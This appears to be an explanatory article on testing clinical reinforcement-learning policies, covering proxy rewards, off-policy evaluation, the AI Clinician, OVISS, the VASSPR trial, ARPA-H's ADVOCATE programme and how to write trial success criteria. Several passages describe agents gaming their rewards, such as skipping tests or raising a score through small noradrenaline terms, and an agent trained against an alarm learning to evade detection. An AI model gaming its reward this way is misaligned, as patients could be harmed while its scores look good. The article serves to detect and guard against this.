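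Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of moments for which someone can supply the true reward. If doctors rated the patient's health at 100 independent moments of care, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. Moments from the same patient are not independent, so the real interval would be wider. The method works better for glucose than for sepsis, because a doctor can say how dangerous a glucose reading is, but survival to day 28 cannot be scored at noon on day 2.

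Another version of the method applies when the true reward is a weighted sum of known measurements. It finds the weights under which the policy would look worst, so the designer can see which measurement the policy neglects. Liu and colleagues didn't use it for glucose, partly because they lacked the medical expertise to choose a suitable set of health measurements, but a hospital team could choose one.

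### Warning signs during training

A trainer can watch for several signs that the reward and the patient's benefit are parting, and each response has a cost.

| Sign | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while an unrewarded outcome gets worse | Go back to the last version before they parted and correct the reward | Lost training, and one fewer independent check if the outcome joins the reward |
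| Doses or patient states leave the recorded range | Penalize divergence from recorded care | The agent can't discover better treatments far from current practice |
| Tests become rarer | Fix the testing schedule, or score the patient's true condition | With a fixed schedule, the agent can't learn which tests to skip |
| Gains vanish in a second simulator | Train in both and use the lower score | More computing, and lost gains wherever the second simulator is the one in error |
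| Behaviour changes abruptly as the model grows | Repeat every check at each size | Slower development |

The unrewarded outcomes are the most useful of these checks, if the designer picks ones that a shortcut would worsen. For a blood pressure reward, these include cardiac output, urine output and the total vasopressor dose. For an agent that prescribes antibiotics and is rewarded for cures, they include deaths, kidney injuries and relapses after discharge. The designer should choose them before training, because a reassuring measurement is easy to find afterwards.

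A simulator makes large checks easy to run. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in kidney injuries from 6% to 8% requires about 2,550 simulated patients per policy. But frequent checking produces false alarms. Checking five outcomes at 20 points in training makes 100 comparisons, and about five of them will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. Before acting on an alarm, the trainer can repeat the comparison on new simulated patients.

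If developers use the check outcomes to choose which version of the agent to keep, those outcomes become weaker evidence of how good that version is. Among 20 equally good versions, the best-looking one will score about 1.9 standard errors above the average by luck alone. The chosen version needs a new set of patients for its final score.

The glucose policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step would have passed a check on individual doses, so the trainer should also compare how long patients spend in each range of glucose or blood pressure. Testing can also drop because patients are healthier and need fewer tests. In a simulator, the trainer can check for this by comparing testing rates among patients whose true condition is the same.

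If gains disappear in a second simulator, the trainer still has to find out which simulator is wrong. The trainer can start with the decisions where the two simulators' predictions differ most. Doctors can review those cases, and the trainer can count how many real patients received the treatment in question.

Pan and colleagues tested whether detectors could flag harmful policies automatically by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They tried three detectors on five traffic and COVID tasks, each with between 10 and 23 policies. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a harmful policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored at least 88% on one task and below 60% on another, and a designer could not know in advance which detector to trust. Because the detectors compare actions, they can also miss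 a slow drift in the patient's state.

Pan and colleagues warn that if such an alarm were added to the reward, the agent would be training against it. The agent could then raise its score by becoming harder to detect, without becoming any safer.

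## Testing a trained policy against real patients

A policy can pass every check in two simulators and still fail with real patients, because both simulators may omit the same harm. The easiest evidence to obtain from real patients is the records of people doctors have already treated. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how patients would have fared under a new policy, even though clinicians chose the recorded treatments.

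### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For each decision, divide the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action by the probability that clinicians take it. Multiplying these ratios over the patient's whole course gives the weight:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clinicians}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

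If $R_i$ is the return for patient $i$ and the file holds $n$ patients, the plain and weighted estimates are

$$\text{plain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i R_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose clinicians give a vasopressor at 25% of steps and the new policy would give it at 75%. Each recorded dose triples a patient's weight in the estimate, and each step without one divides it by three. Over five steps, a patient who got the drug every time counts 3⁵ = 243 times.

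If the five decisions are independent, about one patient in 1,000 gets the drug every time. In a file of 1,000 records, that patient carries about a quarter of the total weight. Suppose the weighted survival of everyone else is 70%. The estimated survival under the new policy is 77% if that patient lived and 53% if they died.

If the file happened to contain three such patients, all survivors, the plain estimate would put survival at 126%. The weighted estimate would be 85%, because it divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. It always stays within the range of recorded outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. With a single record, it equals that patient's outcome whatever the new policy is.

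The effective sample size shows how much information survives the reweighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. In the example, 1,000 patients give about the same precision as 14 equally weighted ones. With 20 steps instead of five, it would take about 23 million patients to match the precision of one.

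Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, describe two alternatives. The direct method fits a model that predicts the return of each action, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would choose. This avoids huge weights, but any error in the model passes straight into the estimate. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses the records to correct it. For a single decision it is

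$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(R_i - \hat Q(s_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat Q(s_i, a_i)$ is the predicted return for the recorded action and $\hat V(s_i)$ is the average prediction for the new policy's choices. Take a patient with a predicted return of 80 under the new policy and 70 for the dose actually given, with a weight of 3. If the patient survives and earns 100, the patient contributes 80 + 3 × 30 = 170. If the patient dies, the contribution is 80 − 3 × 70 = −130. When the prediction of 70 is right, these corrections average out to zero, and when it is wrong, they pull the estimate towards the truth. For longer courses, the same correction runs backwards from the last step to the first.

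The estimate is called "doubly" robust because, in large samples, it is accurate if either the model or the clinicians' action probabilities are correct. Both will be wrong if doctors acted on something that affected survival but is missing from the records. All three methods share this weakness, so agreement between them is only mildly reassuring. Disagreement is more informative, as with SepsisAgent, where estimates of the same clinicians' results differed widely.

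Mandyam and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the records with language models. They took hospital patients who had received potassium or concentrated salt by drip, and used a model to predict the next blood test result if the dose had been different. When the new policy differed a lot from the recorded one, the extra predictions usually improved estimates of its performance, though the gains shrank as the researchers added more. The reward was based on whether a blood level was in the normal range, which a language model can predict fairly well from one dose, but predicting survival after 20 doses is much harder.

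### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician in Nature Medicine in 2018, and it made off-policy evaluation of sepsis policies widely known. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from the MIMIC-III database and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second database covering many US hospitals. The program sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. It gained 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died, with no points for anything in between.

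The researchers built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher than the clinicians'. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. In the second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

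Doctors, not the AI Clinician, chose the doses in that last finding, so confounding by severity could explain it. The estimated value has a different weakness, because the AI Clinician recommends only one dose combination per state, and a patient whose doctor chose another at even one step contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

The AI Clinician soon drew criticism. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined its recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues advised readers of reinforcement learning studies to ask whether the program had the information doctors used, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would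 behave sensibly in future patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the guidelines.

The developers' longer reply in 2019 gave more detail on their methods, but its check of predicted deaths covered only the doctors' own treatment.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four situations in sepsis treatment where a dose would be clearly unsuited to the patient's condition. The original AI Clinician recommended fewer of these hazardous doses than doctors gave in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then retrained the policy with a reward that discouraged such doses, which made it safer without lowering its estimated value. These results are useful evidence that the policy avoids some obvious mistakes, but they don't show that patients would live longer.

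### Fixed time steps

The AI Clinician works in four-hour steps, but doctors make decisions at irregular times. They may change a dose three times in an hour and then leave it alone all night. Frost, Vaidya and Harris tested what happens when researchers group these decisions into equal time steps in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026).

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A controller set the rate of each insulin infusion, which lasted between ten minutes and two hours before the next decision. They made the controller imperfect on purpose to leave room for improvement. They recorded 10 million steps and prepared the data in three ways. One version kept the real decision times, another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and the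 third averaged the data over two-hour or four-hour windows.

They then trained policies on each version, 50 times per algorithm, and ran them on the test patients. The cautious Q-learning methods IQL and CQL clearly beat the controller when trained on the real decision times, but at best matched it when trained on averaged windows. Four-hour windows gave worse results than two-hour ones.

Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, a direct method for decisions over many steps. It predicted returns fairly accurately for IQL and CQL policies trained on the other two versions of the data, but for policies trained on averaged windows, it predicted 1.5- to 3-fold improvements that did not appear when the policies ran.

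Averaging doses over a time window records treatment decisions that nobody made. Suppose an infusion runs at 0.4 units a minute for half an hour and is off for the rest of a four-hour window. The averaged record shows a steady 0.05 units a minute, so training attributes the patient's response to a low, constant dose. Averaging can also make an effect appear to come before its cause. In one example, insulin rose after a meal, but the processed record showed the rise before the meal. An evaluation that uses the same processed records has the same errors, and adding more patients won't remove them.

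The remedy is to keep the real decision times and discount rewards by elapsed time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, a reward two hours later counts for 0.99¹², or about 89%, of its full value, regardless of how many decisions were made in between.

Sepsis policies may not suffer as badly. Frost and colleagues studied a continuous insulin rate, whereas most sepsis agents choose among fixed dose levels, and many studies evaluate these agents by importance sampling. The simulator also has far fewer measurements than a hospital record. But the test is easy enough that anyone using four-hour steps could repeat it in their own simulator.

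### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A narrower decision is easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 dose combinations. Patients in septic shock usually get noradrenaline first, and doctors disagree about when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to add it.

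The policy learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Its reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, MAP, SOFA and the noradrenaline dose. The researchers then applied it to 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals:

| | Clinicians | OVISS policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
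| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The result held across the external databases, so a quirk of the California records is unlikely to explain it.

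The gain in reward is a poor measure of deaths prevented. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC'S of AI* that the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in noradrenaline. About 41% of the external patients died. If the program subtracts the 20 points once per patient, preventing all those deaths would raise the average by about 8 points, or 16 if survivors also received 20. The rest of a 31-point gain would have to come from the other terms. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards for lowering noradrenaline can accumulate hour by hour until they outweigh the penalty for death. Vasopressin lets doctors use less noradrenaline, so giving it can raise the reward even if it saves nobody.

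The odds ratio concerns deaths directly, but it is open to confounding. The researchers adjusted for many measurements, but they did not have the source of infection, culture results or the time until surgeons or other doctors dealt with that source. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics to the list. They cite an E-value of 1.46, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio $r$ above 1 (inverted first if it is below 1), the formula is

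$$E = r + \sqrt{r(r-1)}$$

Death was common here, so an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, and $E$ is 1.46. A factor could explain the result if it were associated with both departures from the policy and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. If its effect on death were stronger, a weaker association with departures would be enough. In the hospital pneumonia studies that the FDA reviewed, late or inadequate antibiotics roughly tripled the death rate. If poor antibiotic treatment had that effect here, it could explain the result by being only about 1.2 times as common among patients whose care departed from the policy.

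The study also compared the policy with simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once noradrenaline exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues consider these rules too easy to beat, since guidelines already suggest starting earlier, and propose a threshold of 0.25 instead. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) describes observational results in which patients who started vasopressin at higher noradrenaline doses or lactate levels had higher mortality, but attributes this to how ill they already were rather than to when they started the drug.

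A randomised trial, VASSPR, has since tested when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between adding vasopressin at a noradrenaline dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until the dose reached 0.4. The OVISS policy's median of 0.20 lies between those thresholds. In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that, among 3,959 patients in what is evidently this trial, starting early improved neither survival nor recovery.

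VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds, so it doesn't refute a policy that weighs many measurements. But much of the appeal of OVISS was that earlier and more frequent vasopressin might save lives, and the trial found no sign of that. The margin of error on the difference in deaths is about 3 percentage points either way. That is smaller than the fall of about 4.5 points that OVISS's odds ratio would mean if it applied to everyone at the 33% mortality Peltan and colleagues expected. A smaller benefit, or one limited to certain patients, is still possible.

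### The evidence ladder

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (September 2026) arranges the work into six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The failures below come from cases already discussed, except the last two, which are invented.

| Step | Question | How a project can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the task match the real decision? | The agent "chooses" a blood pressure, which doctors can't set directly |
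| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | They omit antibiotics |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear better than current care? | One patient carries a quarter of the weight |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | A slightly higher penalty for kidney injury reverses the decision |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when people use it? | Doctors see the advice too late |
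| Monitoring after launch | Does the benefit last? | A new drug changes which patients need treatment |

OVISS got far through these steps for a study of records, with data from external hospitals and several sensitivity analyses. The VASSPR result shows how much the fifth step can still change the conclusion.

The paper warns against writing absolute exclusions only as large penalties, and that warning applies to the retrained AI Clinician. Its new reward made hazardous doses less common, but only a rule outside the reward can block them every time. Such exclusions should be settled in the first step, before anyone trains a policy.

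The fifth step has several stages. A hospital can first run the policy and record its recommendations without showing them to anyone. This reveals missing data, late results and absurd doses at no risk to patients. The hospital can then show the advice to a few doctors before running a controlled trial. Once doctors see the advice, the hospital is testing the policy and the doctors together. A good policy may not help patients if doctors override it half the time, so the trial has to record every override.

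After launch, the hospital tracks the policy's doses, how often clinicians override them, and outcomes in different groups of patients. If these drift, the hospital goes back to an earlier version. It also needs to decide what happens when the best dose is uncertain. A policy that refers unusual cases to a doctor covers fewer patients but may do more good than one that always recommends a dose.

### Trials in patients

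Insulin dosing is a natural place to start because glucose responds within hours and staff can correct a low reading. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang et al., 2023) describes RL-DITR, an agent that learned insulin dosing by interacting with a model of the patient. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Mean daily glucose, the primary outcome, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L during the trial. No one had severe hypoglycaemia, or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids.

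This shows that the agent can work in practice, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. The outcome is also a surrogate. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but in a sample that small, this is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a 2025 trial, included the comparison group that RL-DITR lacked. Patients with type 2 diabetes all received insulin for a day, and then the trial randomly assigned them to doses from a program or from physicians. It balanced the groups by hospital and long-term glucose control, and patients didn't know which method set their doses. The program may not have been trained by reinforcement learning, but the same design could test an agent trained in simulation.

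The evidence for GLUCOSE, an insulin policy for patients after heart surgery, comes from records and from comparison with clinicians' judgment, so it doesn't measure what happens to patients who receive the policy's doses. Desman and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained the policy on 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward in internal testing was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. In 649 patients from outside the training data, the policy scored −0.63 and clinicians −1.02, an advantage less than a third as large. The researchers also found its doses comparable to or better than those of senior clinicians in accuracy, safety and acceptability.

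In an earlier study, *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop propofol anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas, 2014), an agent controlled the dose of the sedative propofol in healthy volunteers. It kept a brain-wave index of sedation closer to its target than published controllers had. This index is also a surrogate, and the agent was compared with results from other studies rather than with a randomised group.

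Randomisation is more common in health apps, where sending the wrong message rarely hurts anyone. A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises the same person's treatment, for example by deciding at random each afternoon whether to suggest a walk. This can show which messages work and when. But *The Evidence Ladder* notes that these trials often measure an immediate response, such as steps in the next half hour, and that an increase in steps may not lead to better health a year later.

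### What ADVOCATE requires

The most ambitious planned test of a treatment agent is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). It funds an agent that would look after people with heart failure or a previous heart attack between clinic visits. The agent would change some prescriptions by itself. A second agent would supervise it and send risky decisions to a clinician.

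ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets thresholds for two years of development. These are the main ones for the treatment agent:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning | On synthetic data | With simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions, such as prescriptions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
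| Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |

The threshold for serious errors is 3%, but its denominator is not stated. If it is 3% of interactions, a patient who uses the agent once a week has a 79% chance of at least one serious error in a year. A threshold of 3% of patients would be far stricter. The other thresholds apply to the agent's decisions, not to what happens to the patient afterwards.

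Health systems will first measure patient outcomes in the final 15 months, when they will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and track hospital admissions for heart disease, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. This is a much better test than those in either year of development. But the table of thresholds stops at the second year, and each health system designs its own study, so the solicitation doesn't specify how large a fall in admissions would count as success. The solicitation also includes a request for data on costs. An agent that saves money without changing outcomes might well be worth using, but that would be a different claim from saying that it improves patients' health.

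ARPA-H has since chosen three teams to build the treatment agent: Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc. Stanford will build the supervisor, and Duke and Kaiser Permanente will run it in their health systems. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The developers must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts.

### Writing a success criterion

Investigators should define success in writing before the first patient enters such a trial, while nobody knows which definition would make the policy look best. VASSPR's protocol is a good model. Its primary outcome is death from any cause within 28 days, in or out of hospital. Counting only deaths in hospital would have favoured whichever strategy led doctors to discharge dying patients sooner.

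The time point should be late enough for the harm to appear. For a vasopressor policy, 28 days is reasonable. An infection trial needs one of the stricter definitions of cure and follow-up long enough to catch relapses. The heart-failure agent would need months of follow-up at least, since a dose that improves breathlessness within a week can damage the kidneys months later.

Every other outcome also needs a value for patients who die. VASSPR counts days without dialysis or similar kidney support up to day 28 and assigns −1 to anyone who dies. A value of 0 would tie patients who died with survivors who needed support throughout. Peltan and colleagues analyse these values as ranks, so the value for death only has to be lower than any survivor's. An ordinary average would treat death as just one day worse than four weeks of kidney support, which is plainly wrong.

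Researchers often replace the smallest effect that would be worthwhile for patients with the smallest effect they can recruit enough patients to detect. VASSPR's planners expected 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%. A fall to 31% would also be worthwhile from a program that costs little to run, but detecting it would take about 8,500 patients in each group. If researchers can't recruit that many, they should state in the protocol that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit.

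The protocol should also name the exact version of the policy, because a policy that keeps learning during the trial is a different treatment by the end. The analysis should keep patients in the group they were assigned to, even when their doctors ignored the policy's advice. Otherwise the policy's group will tend to be left with the straightforward cases, where doctors are more likely to follow the advice.

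A stopping rule for harm should be easier to trigger than one for benefit. VASSPR's single formal check for benefit used a conservative standard, which by convention requires a difference of about three standard errors, and an independent board reviewed safety every six months. A looser rule for harm could have helped in the 546C88 trial. With that trial's final death rates of 59% and 49%, and 200 patients in each group, a rule that pauses the trial at two standard errors has about an even chance of triggering, compared with about 16% for a rule set at three. However, with four equally spaced checks, the two-standard-error rule would wrongly pause about 6% of trials of a harmless policy.

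For an agent that doses vasopressors in septic shock, the complete criterion might read: "The trial compares deaths from any cause within 28 days of randomisation between the assigned groups. The policy succeeds if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rate (policy minus control) lies entirely below zero. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 33% to 31%. An independent board checks deaths after each quarter of the patients and pauses the trial if the death rate in the policy group is higher by two standard errors."
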